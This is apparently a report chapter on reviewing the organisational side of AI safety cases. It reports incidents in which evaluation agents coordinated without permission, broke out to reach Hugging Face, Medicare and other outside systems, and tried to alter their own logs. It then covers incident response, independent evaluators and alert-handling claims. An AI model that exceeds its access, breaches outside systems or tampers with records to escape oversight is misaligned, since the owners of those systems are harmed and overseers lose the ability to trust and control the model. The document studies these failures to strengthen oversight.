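The evidence was also split between the two companies. When OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. The companies had been in contact about customer data on 17 July, but the technical report does not establish whether Hugging Face had already found the server's name by then.

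### Whether the repair removed the cause

Responders treated the event as a security fault in one service, and on 5 and 6 July they closed the weaknesses they had found there. On 8 July the agents were on the internet again by another route. They still had the same reason to look for a way out. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

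A useful check is to ask whether a slightly different incident would still have happened if the repair had been in place a month earlier. For the July repair, this became clear within days.

OpenAI announced broader repairs in August. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It promises clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules address the organisational cause, at least on paper. The better-known repair, monitoring the agents' written reasoning, addresses late detection, but an alert had already reached people two weeks before the breach and they decided to do nothing.

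The new 30-minute rule, under which responders pause a run unless they can show that the alert is a false positive, might have changed that decision. But on 27 June the responders had a true alert about behaviour they considered tolerable. If staff treat "real, but normal for a hacking test" as a false positive, the rule will change little. The company could test this by giving on-call staff a disguised version of the June alert, with a different kind of unauthorised co-operation because everyone at OpenAI now knows about message boards.

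The reviewer should also check that the repair was complete. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but six days later somebody found another copy in use.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents in detail, including how about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. A safety case can therefore cite METR for what the agents did, but not for the claim that OpenAI's staff responded well.

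Sources differ on the dates. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) both give the period as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July, which would include the June alert. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and they had to trust OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps in those ten days.

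OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where its text notes otherwise, no redaction removed information important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR stands by its conclusions, but discloses that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. A reviewer should give METR credit for being unusually frank, but read the mild passages with more caution.

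Two further weaknesses are specific to AI incidents. The investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Some agents had also tried to alter their own records. METR found no case in which an agent succeeded in changing a log afterwards, but it could not rule this out. A reviewer reconstructing what the staff did should rely where possible on pager records, calendars and messages from systems that the agents could not reach.

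One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash. METR had already asked companies in late July to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's central questions are about the agents' motives and how training produced them. The organisational part of a safety case also requires interviews with the people who were on call on 27 June.

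### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic's incidents came from a false belief about another firm's equipment. Three Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations while attempting capture-the-flag exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the internet connected (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*).

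The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July.

The false claim here would have been something like "the test environment cannot reach the internet". The firms miscommunicated, and each may have thought the other had checked. Competence was probably lacking too, because a simple connection check before each batch of tests should have exposed the mistake. British nuclear operators must be "intelligent customers" who can judge a contractor's work, and by that standard Anthropic was responsible for the claim even though it did not own the equipment.

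The evidence about culture is mixed. Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter that Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The second point is serious. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* adds that two of the three victims had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could not have relied on them to raise the alarm. But a company that searches its own records within two days of a rival's disclosure is learning in the way James Reason recommended. The earlier delay is still hard to excuse on grounds of difficulty, since the search took about a day once somebody ordered it. These accounts do not establish whether cost or deadlines had discouraged anyone from ordering it sooner.

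Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, again places the misconfiguration in a third party's environment. It also describes a separate incident during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Fixing the misconfiguration would not have prevented this incident, so the misconfiguration was only part of the cause.

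ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was still analysing the incidents at that point and had only planned an independent review with METR. The company had also announced new rules for third-party testers and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Moving the engineers is some evidence of commitment, because it leaves fewer people for product work. The new rules would address the cause more directly if they require a named person at each firm to confirm what the test environment can reach before a test starts.

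Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for it, including a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. These tests will show whether a new model would repeat the last incident, but they reveal less about whether the auditors would catch a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic calls this unsettled science, so it would be unfair to blame the failure on the auditors' competence alone.

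### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

A claim such as "if our agents enter an outside system, we will tell its owner within three days of finding out" would have been false even on the most favourable reading. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so keeping quiet would have achieved little. The Medicare case is better evidence of what OpenAI does when it may be the only one that knows about an incident.

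In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it still had to clarify who was responsible for certain decisions, including notifying affected parties. It reported to the Australian government 15 days later. Either the August repairs were not yet working, or they were working and allowed a delay this long.

The dates show that communication failed, but not why. Staff may have needed weeks to work out whose system it was, which would be a matter of competence. They may have known at once and waited for lawyers, or managers may have wanted to avoid more bad publicity while the company was preparing to sell shares. The reviewer would learn most from the first internal message that mentions Medicare and its list of recipients.

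### Reading the number of reports

Incident counts depend on how hard people look for incidents and how willing they are to report them, so an organisation that reports candidly can have a higher count than one that stays silent. For example, Anthropic knew of none of its three breaches on 22 July and all of them two days later, although its models had not become more dangerous in between.

The rate can also mislead. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the breaches in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. Even a rate this low can produce several breaches within a few months, because a company can do 141,006 runs in that time. The six runs also belong to only three incidents, all with a similar cause, so the next misconfiguration could lead to breaches in no runs or in fifty.

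Suppose that reports of agents exceeding their permissions at the hypothetical developer rise from 6 in one quarter to 30 in the next. Either the agents are behaving worse or the staff are reporting more. To find out, a reviewer can search the logs without looking at the reports. If she finds 40 cases, 12 of which staff had also reported, then staff reported 12 out of 40, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all cases, the total is about

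30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both the staff and the reviewer will find the blatant cases more easily, so the true total is probably above 100. If the reviewer does the same for the previous quarter and gets a similar total, the rise in reports is good news, because it means staff are reporting a larger share of the cases.

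The time from an event to its report is harder to misread than a count, provided that the developer includes events nobody reported. If staff report 30 of 100 events, and file 15 of those reports on the day of the event, the company can say that its typical report is prompt. But staff reported only 15% of all events the same day.

It is useful to compare junior staff's share of the reports with their share of the work. If junior engineers read 60% of the transcripts but file 20% of the reports, they may be passing their worries to a senior colleague who decides which ones to record. A sudden fall in their share, for instance after a dismissal, is a good reason to talk to them.

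The developer should also count how many reports led to a change. Staff can inflate this figure by adding a sentence to the handbook after each report, so the reviewer should check whether the same kind of event happened again after the change. OpenAI's response in early July would have done well on this check on 6 July but badly two days later.

### What a clean record proves

Companies like to cite the absence of serious incidents. Suppose that the hypothetical developer has launched 12 models without one. If every launch had the same chance *p* of a serious incident, the chance of 12 clean launches in a row would be (1 − *p*)^12. The highest value of *p* that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

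1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

So the record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a serious incident in more than one launch in five. To lower that upper bound to 1%, the developer would need 299 launches without a serious incident, which would take almost 25 years at one launch a month.

Even 22% is too low if risk grows from one launch to the next. It probably does, because models become more capable, and the early launches therefore reveal less about the next one. If each launch is a quarter riskier than the one before, the same clean record is consistent with a risk of up to about 53% for the twelfth launch and 66% for the thirteenth. The figure of a quarter is invented, but a developer that uses the 22% has to argue that risk does not grow between launches.

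The developer may also have had incidents it hasn't noticed yet. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. If the developer launches monthly and could take as long to notice an incident, it should leave out its last three launches. That would leave nine and raise the upper bound to about 28%.

The clean record is some evidence against the claim that half of all launches end in disaster. But safety cases for frontier models aim to show risks far below 1%, and 12 launches are almost no evidence of a risk that low. The developer can learn more from near misses, because it has enough of them to count.

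### The hindsight objection

Investigators find a bad culture after any accident because they know the outcome and search the records for warnings, which they will find in a company that produces thousands of messages a day. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the hazards behind past disasters were typically well known beforehand and that people did not act on them. A sceptic can reply that every large organisation has known hazards that nobody is acting on, and that most of these organisations never appear in a study of disasters. The paper itself describes the preconditions of disaster as widespread in the information technology sector, so they are a poor guide to which companies will have one.

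OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face breach, both published on 26 August, show how unsettled such judgements are. Both refer to the benefit of hindsight, but OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the blog post that they "should have".

The reviewer can limit hindsight bias by judging each decision only on what the person knew at the time. On 27 June the responders had already found agents co-operating without permission, so it is fair to ask why they let the run continue, but not to expect them to have foreseen the Hugging Face incident. The reviewer also needs to know how many similar alerts they had dealt with that month. Their decision was an understandable mistake if they had already seen 200 harmless ones, but it is much harder to defend if this was the first. OpenAI has not published that number in either account.

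The developer can also compare the week before an incident with ordinary weeks. It gives an outsider the records of that week and of nine quiet weeks, with the dates and the outcome removed, and asks her to pick out the week that preceded the incident. If ignored warnings are just as common in the quiet weeks, they do not explain the incident, though they may still be a year-round problem at the company.

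The best protection against hindsight is to write down the claims and the expected signs beforehand. In January, the hypothetical developer could record what it would expect to see by June if its claim about alerts were false. The signs might include engineers closing true alerts as "expected behaviour", runs restarting before anyone outside the research team has signed off, and the incident lead hearing about odd behaviour days after a researcher first saw it. If these signs appear, nobody can dismiss them as a story that investigators put together after the accident. If an accident happens without any of them, the developer has to admit that it was watching for the wrong things.

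The list of signs does not have to predict what the agents will do, so someone could have listed the right signs in January 2026, even though hardly anyone was expecting agents to build a message board. For example, "A researcher who sees an agent do something she cannot explain will tell the incident lead the same day" would have been a reasonable claim then, and the sighting in late May would have tested it more than six weeks before the breach.

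## Reviewing the organisational argument and keeping it current

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The fleet had a safety case, about 18 months old, and an independent adviser had signed it off.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that if the people who wrote the safety case had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the danger and the crash would not have happened.

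### How three organisations approved the Nimrod

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave states that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups.

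At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off, and later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

QinetiQ made no use of its independence, although an organisation chart would have shown it as a separate company from the one whose work it was checking. A reviewer of an AI safety case should therefore state what she read, whom she interviewed and how long she spent, so that anyone relying on her approval can judge how far to trust it.

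The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not supervise that person properly. Its parent organisation was under orders to cut costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that ambitious officers had needed to master airworthiness in the 1990s but their budgets by 2004.

Most of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. In November 2004, while they were still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a wake-up call.

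According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, so haste or a small budget alone cannot explain the failure. Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight about which hazard had killed the crew, but even without it, anyone who had counted the open hazards in 2005 would have known that the work was unfinished.

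*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) argues that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" instead of real safety. The documents were often very long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

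Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. AI developers mostly write their own already, but they can repeat the Nimrod mistake internally if a specialist team or an AI tool writes the whole organisational argument without anyone speaking to the engineers on the night rota. A reviewer can check for this by asking one of those engineers to read the claims about her job and mark any that are wrong.

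### Objections to safety cases

Some critics think the method itself encourages such failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias, and hazard analysts try to avoid it by first working out how the system could cause harm.

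Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, makes a similar objection about AI. He thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He prefers reports that set out the risks, partly because he doubts that companies will be able to make strong safety cases soon, or that they would slow down on their own if they couldn't. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the first papers on AI safety cases, expects the opposite effect. He thinks most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking, and that his own understanding of how to prevent harm improved when he worked on them.

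Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on when the writing starts. An author who begins in the week before a launch knows which answer her managers want. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, mainly to bring together evidence about risk during the work. An evaluator who records a weakness before anyone has set a release date has less reason to play it down than one who finds it shortly before launch. But starting early only partly solves the problem, because by the third revision the company may have spent a year and a great deal of money on the model, and the author has already defended it twice.

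The objection is stronger for the organisational argument than for the technical one, because the author is writing about her colleagues and soft evidence is easy to read generously. For example, she could describe the engineers' score of 17 out of 20 planted alerts as "consistent with the 95% standard", which is true but misleading.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The name does not seem to have lasted. Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD has since considered and rejected risk cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC*, keeps the old term in its title. However, the manual has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod, and ONR gives its nuclear inspectors an appendix on the same subject.

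A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to pay somebody else to look for defeaters. In his speech, Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned that a safety case needs both a person to develop it and a person to challenge it, and that the skills for challenging are too often missing. A reviewer's approval is useful evidence only if she would probably have refused to approve a bad case. Suppose that the board initially thinks there is a 70% chance that its safety case is sound. One reviewer approves 95% of sound cases and 90% of unsound ones. Her approval raises the probability to

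0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 71%

If a reviewer approves 80% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones, his approval raises the probability that a case is sound from about 70% to about 90%. Approval from a reviewer who never refuses a case would not raise it at all, so the board should ask any reviewer how many cases he has refused, and why. The board could also pay him a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each defeater that changes a verdict. Somebody outside the company should decide whether it did. If he gets a bonus for every defeater, he may submit many trivial ones.

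None of this shows that safety cases make systems safer, and as the first section noted, even their supporters concede that the evidence is inconclusive. According to *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, researchers would first need to establish what people need from a safety case and how the practice is supposed to meet those needs, including what it looks like when it is going badly. They would then need to choose research methods and settings that could measure whether it works.

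An AI developer could run a small experiment of this kind by giving two teams the same description of an agent system with ten hidden hazards, asking one team for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and counting how many hazards each team finds. One trial would prove little, because one team might be better at finding hazards. But with 20 pairs of teams, the company would have more evidence than it has now about the effect that Leveson and Greenblatt fear.

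Haddon-Cave compared bad safety cases to a comfort blanket, but he still called safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. A risk report would need much the same evidence for the organisational argument as a safety case, such as how many alerts engineers miss and who has stopped a run. The main difference is that a safety case also commits the developer to saying whether what this evidence shows is good enough.

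### Who could do the review, and who would pay

A company's internal auditors can see more than any outsider and can start immediately. If they report to the board, the head of research does not control their budget. But they probably hold shares in the company, like the people they are checking, and may later want jobs in other departments. ONR's inspectors may ask a nuclear operator's internal regulator for its opinion, but they treat it as one source among several and also interview others, from board members to the workforce.

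Hired auditors are more independent, but the company still pays them and can replace them. They may also check the wrong things. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. In the same way, an auditor could confirm that every engineer on the night rota had completed the two-day course without finding out whether they could recognise a genuine alert.

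Since September 2026 AI companies have been trying a third arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and in October announced that a team from METR had arrived. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French press account, six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague.

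METR can publish its findings about risk levels, incidents and Anthropic's practices without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. These terms allow METR to examine culture and competence, because "practices" include how staff treat alerts and who can stop a run.

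However, the terms exclude some material, including customer data, protected communications with lawyers and the architecture of the models. Excluding the communications with lawyers could matter a great deal for claims about incentives. If an employee says that the company punished her for raising a concern, much of the evidence may be in the company's correspondence with its lawyers. A reviewer who can't see that correspondence can't determine whether the company retaliated, and should state this in the report.

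Financial ties between evaluators and developers cause a different problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may technically meet Anthropic's standard, but the managers who sell services with Anthropic may still not want a harsh report. The developer could reduce the problem by letting somebody else choose the assessors and by agreeing the fee before they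 start.

Non-profit evaluators avoid some of these conflicts, but they are few and small. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was, as always, money (the report is also available as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). If the companies fund the whole field, evaluators may become reluctant to offend them. A levy on all large developers, collected and distributed by an outside body, would remove this pressure, though someone would have to enforce it.

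OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November. Thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Thezvi finds this plausible because those commitments were less demanding than Altman's pledge.

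Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This approach suits organisational arguments well, provided that the developer makes claims about its organisation. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if the company ignores their findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the model alone miss many risks, because these also depend on the developer's procedures, controls and norms, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo gains work if companies accept this argument, but OpenAI's handling of the June alert before the Hugging Face breach is a good example, because no test of a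 finished model would have revealed it.

Embedding an evaluator in a company is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk to her. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about phone searches for messages to outside parties. OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. An embedded reviewer could test for this fear by counting how many employees approach her uninvited and checking whether any of them work on the night rota.

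### What auditors have to examine

Three developments in 2026 may lead to more outside audits. They differ in how much they require auditors to find out about an organisation.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should withstand attempts at deception. Because the definition includes practices, auditors could examine culture and competence. But there is no agreed standard for how well an engineer should recognise alerts, so for now auditors would mostly check claims the developer had chosen to make.

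Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own published framework, they will learn about culture and competence only where the framework contains promises about them. The ratings by Stelling and colleagues showed that most frameworks contain few such promises. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with the changes they would have to catch, since a developer might reorganise its safety staff twice and release several models between audits.

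In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and its wording does not mention culture or competence. A company could keep it by hiring a firm to test its models for dangerous skills, without letting that firm interview any staff. It could also invite a much deeper review under the same pledge.

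Of the three, the auditing proposal would examine the organisation most deeply, but nobody is required to follow it. Until a law or an agreed standard specifies what auditors must examine, the contract between the developer and the reviewer will largely determine it. The contract should therefore give the reviewer the right to interview anyone named in the organisational argument, read pay and promotion rules, search logs and publish her verdicts. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed that even a skilled and candid reviewer can miss the organisational questions if the agreed scope excludes them.

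### A verdict on the alert claim

In December, a reviewer examines the hypothetical developer's claim that, from January to June, people will stop dangerous agents in time. The developer has dropped the word "whenever" and now claims that engineers will stop the agent within 30 minutes for at least 80% of genuine priority alerts. It has also acted on some of the weaknesses its autumn tests revealed. The reviewer gives each branch of the argument one of three verdicts.

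| Branch | Evidence offered | Defeater | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reach a person | Engineers opened all 40 planted alerts within 5 minutes. | Only three engineers may now work alone at night, and they are tired. | Accepted, if runs pause automatically when nobody opens an alert. |
| That person can judge them | Each of the three recognised 59 out of 59 replayed alerts. | A dangerous agent leaves its plan out of its written reasoning. | Accepted, if all three pass a further test with misleading reasoning before January. |
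| That person will report them | The handbook requires it, and 90% of staff who answered a survey feel able to object to a launch. | Engineers log awkward alerts as monitor errors. | Rejected. |
| That person can stop the run | In a November drill, an engineer stopped a real, expensive run without phoning anyone. | The other two might still ring the head of research first. | Accepted, if both stop a run unaided in further drills before January. |
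| The company does not penalise stopping | New bonus rules disregard stopped runs. | Managers could still penalise people through promotions. | Accepted, if the reviewer can read the promotion files after the next round. |

The first two branches affect each other. The developer sensibly stopped assigning solo nights to the engineer who had missed most of her planted alerts, but each of the other three is now on call every third night instead of every fourth. The person on call is now more likely to be able to judge an alert, but also more likely to be asleep when it arrives. The automatic pause covers alerts that nobody opens, but a tired engineer may also misjudge the ones she does open, so the reviewer asks for some of the further tests to take place at the end of a run of nights.

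A condition needs a deadline, a person responsible for meeting it and a consequence if it isn't met. BAE left many of the Nimrod's hazards open with only a vague recommendation of further work, and the project team signed the case off anyway. In this case, if the developer misses a January deadline, the verdict becomes a rejection without another meeting. The promotion files won't exist until later, so the reviewer can accept the last branch only provisionally, and the developer has to accept that the reviewer may later withdraw her verdict.

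She rejects the branch on reporting because of evidence in the logs. Over the past year, engineers closed 30 priority alerts as monitor errors, but the monitor was right in six of these cases. Five of the six concerned senior researchers' runs, although only a third of all priority alerts did. If the engineers' mistakes had been unrelated to who owned the run, five or more of the six would have involved senior researchers' runs only about one time in 56. The survey also supports her decision, since most of the respondents in the evaluation and rota teams did not feel able to object.

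The engineers logged only two other genuine alerts in that year, so they logged two out of eight correctly. Even if every other step worked perfectly, the share of genuine alerts for which people stop the agent in time would be

1 × 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 25%

Eight alerts are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. Even 65% is well below the 80% the developer claims. If the true rate for this step is 65%, improving the paging system, the training or the stop button cannot raise the overall rate above 65%.

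A reviewer who averaged the branches' scores would miss this. Scores of 9, 9, 2, 9 and 9 out of 10 average 7.6, which looks like a pass. Averages suit a list of separate benefits, but here an agent keeps running if any one of the first four steps fails.

The developer's managers might reply that some of the six alerts were closed by honest mistake, since the weakest engineer was still working alone at the time. The reviewer checks and finds that this engineer closed only one of them. Even if the others were also closed by honest mistake, the branch on judging alerts would fail instead, and the top claim would still be false.

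The reviewer therefore rejects the claim, and the developer cannot count its engineers as a safeguard in January. The developer can restrict the agents' access or change the system so that it relies less on candour. For example, every priority alert could pause the run automatically, and the run could restart only when the incident lead had recorded why it was safe. There were 32 priority alerts last year, excluding the planted ones, so if each pause lasts four hours, the total delay across the year's runs is 128 hours, or a little over five days. That is a small delay for removing the opportunity to suppress an alert, though the reviewer would then need evidence that the incident lead reads the logs and refuses some restarts.

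### Changes that should reopen the case

Suppose the developer makes these repairs and the reviewer accepts the revised case in February. Her verdict applies to the company as it was when she reviewed it. The developer should list in advance the changes that would require reopening particular claims, because a manager who has just announced a reorganisation is unlikely to decide that it undermines the safety case.

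| Change | Claims to reopen | What to check before the change |
|---|---|---|
| A night engineer or the incident lead leaves | Alerts reach a person who can judge them | Count the qualified people left, and test the replacement. |
| A reorganisation | Alerts reach a person; that person can stop the run | Send a test alert at 3 a.m. under the new structure, and ask who can approve a restart. |
| New pay terms, or a sale of shares | People report alerts; the company does not penalise stopping | Work out what stopping a run would cost an engineer under the new terms. |
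| A faster release schedule | Every claim with a time limit or a staffing level | Compare the hours that the safety work needs with the hours that staff will have. |
| A more capable model | People can judge alerts; 30 minutes is quick enough | Replay the new model's behaviour to the engineers, and estimate the fastest serious harm again. |

Departments may not know that a safety case depends on their decisions. Finance, for example, might change the bonus formula without having heard of the night rota. Somebody should give each department a short list of the changes it must report before making them. Finance's list may have only one or two items.

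Licence Condition 36, reproduced in ONR's *LC 36*, legally requires nuclear operators in Britain to control any change to their organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify each change by its significance for safety, write a justification for it, and send the justification to ONR where appropriate. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it. OpenAI was under no comparable condition when it split up its preparedness team.

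Under ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), operators should judge a change by the harm it could do if they planned or implemented it badly, before they take account of any precautions. They assume that every post and every change could affect safety unless they can show otherwise. A qualified person approves the change before it happens, and somebody monitors it and reviews the results afterwards. The operator should be able to reverse it where possible. The process also covers changes to the board, and operators have to consider the effects of a parent company's decisions.

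ONR warns about "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into small ones and assesses each separately. Suppose the hypothetical developer has hired enough engineers to reach the six it needs to keep someone at the monitor at all times. In March one moves to a product team. In April another leaves and isn't replaced, and in May a third starts spending half her time on filters. Each change looks minor because it affects only one person, but together they reduce the rota to the equivalent of three and a half engineers without anyone having decided on a cut that large. A register of all such changes would reveal the shortfall if someone compared the remaining staff with the six the rota needs, rather than with last month's staffing.

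ONR's approach requires less paperwork than an AI company that reorganises often might fear. Replacing one qualified person with another need not trigger the process, low-hazard sites can use a simpler version, and a new organisation can have arrangements flexible enough to help it develop. For the developer's rota, a one-page assessment might be enough, listing the change, the claims it affects, the worst plausible result, the precautions and the person who approved it. If a company changes too quickly to write one page about the people who respond to dangerous agents, the reviewer has good reason to doubt that anyone knows who those people are.

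A stronger objection is that the most dangerous changes may happen without anyone deciding to make them. If the time engineers take to open an alert gradually rises from five minutes to twelve, nobody has proposed a change, so nobody assesses it. The developer therefore needs routine measurements as well as a list of triggers. Every month it could check the figures in the safety case against current opening times, the share of alerts that engineers close as monitor errors, and the number of qualified people on the rota. If a result fell outside the agreed limits, the developer would reopen the claim, even if there were a good explanation.

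The case should also have an automatically enforced expiry date, because managers can easily postpone a review during a busy launch. The reviewer accepted the developer's claims only until the end of June. If nobody has renewed the case by then, the agents lose their access to the research computers on 1 July.
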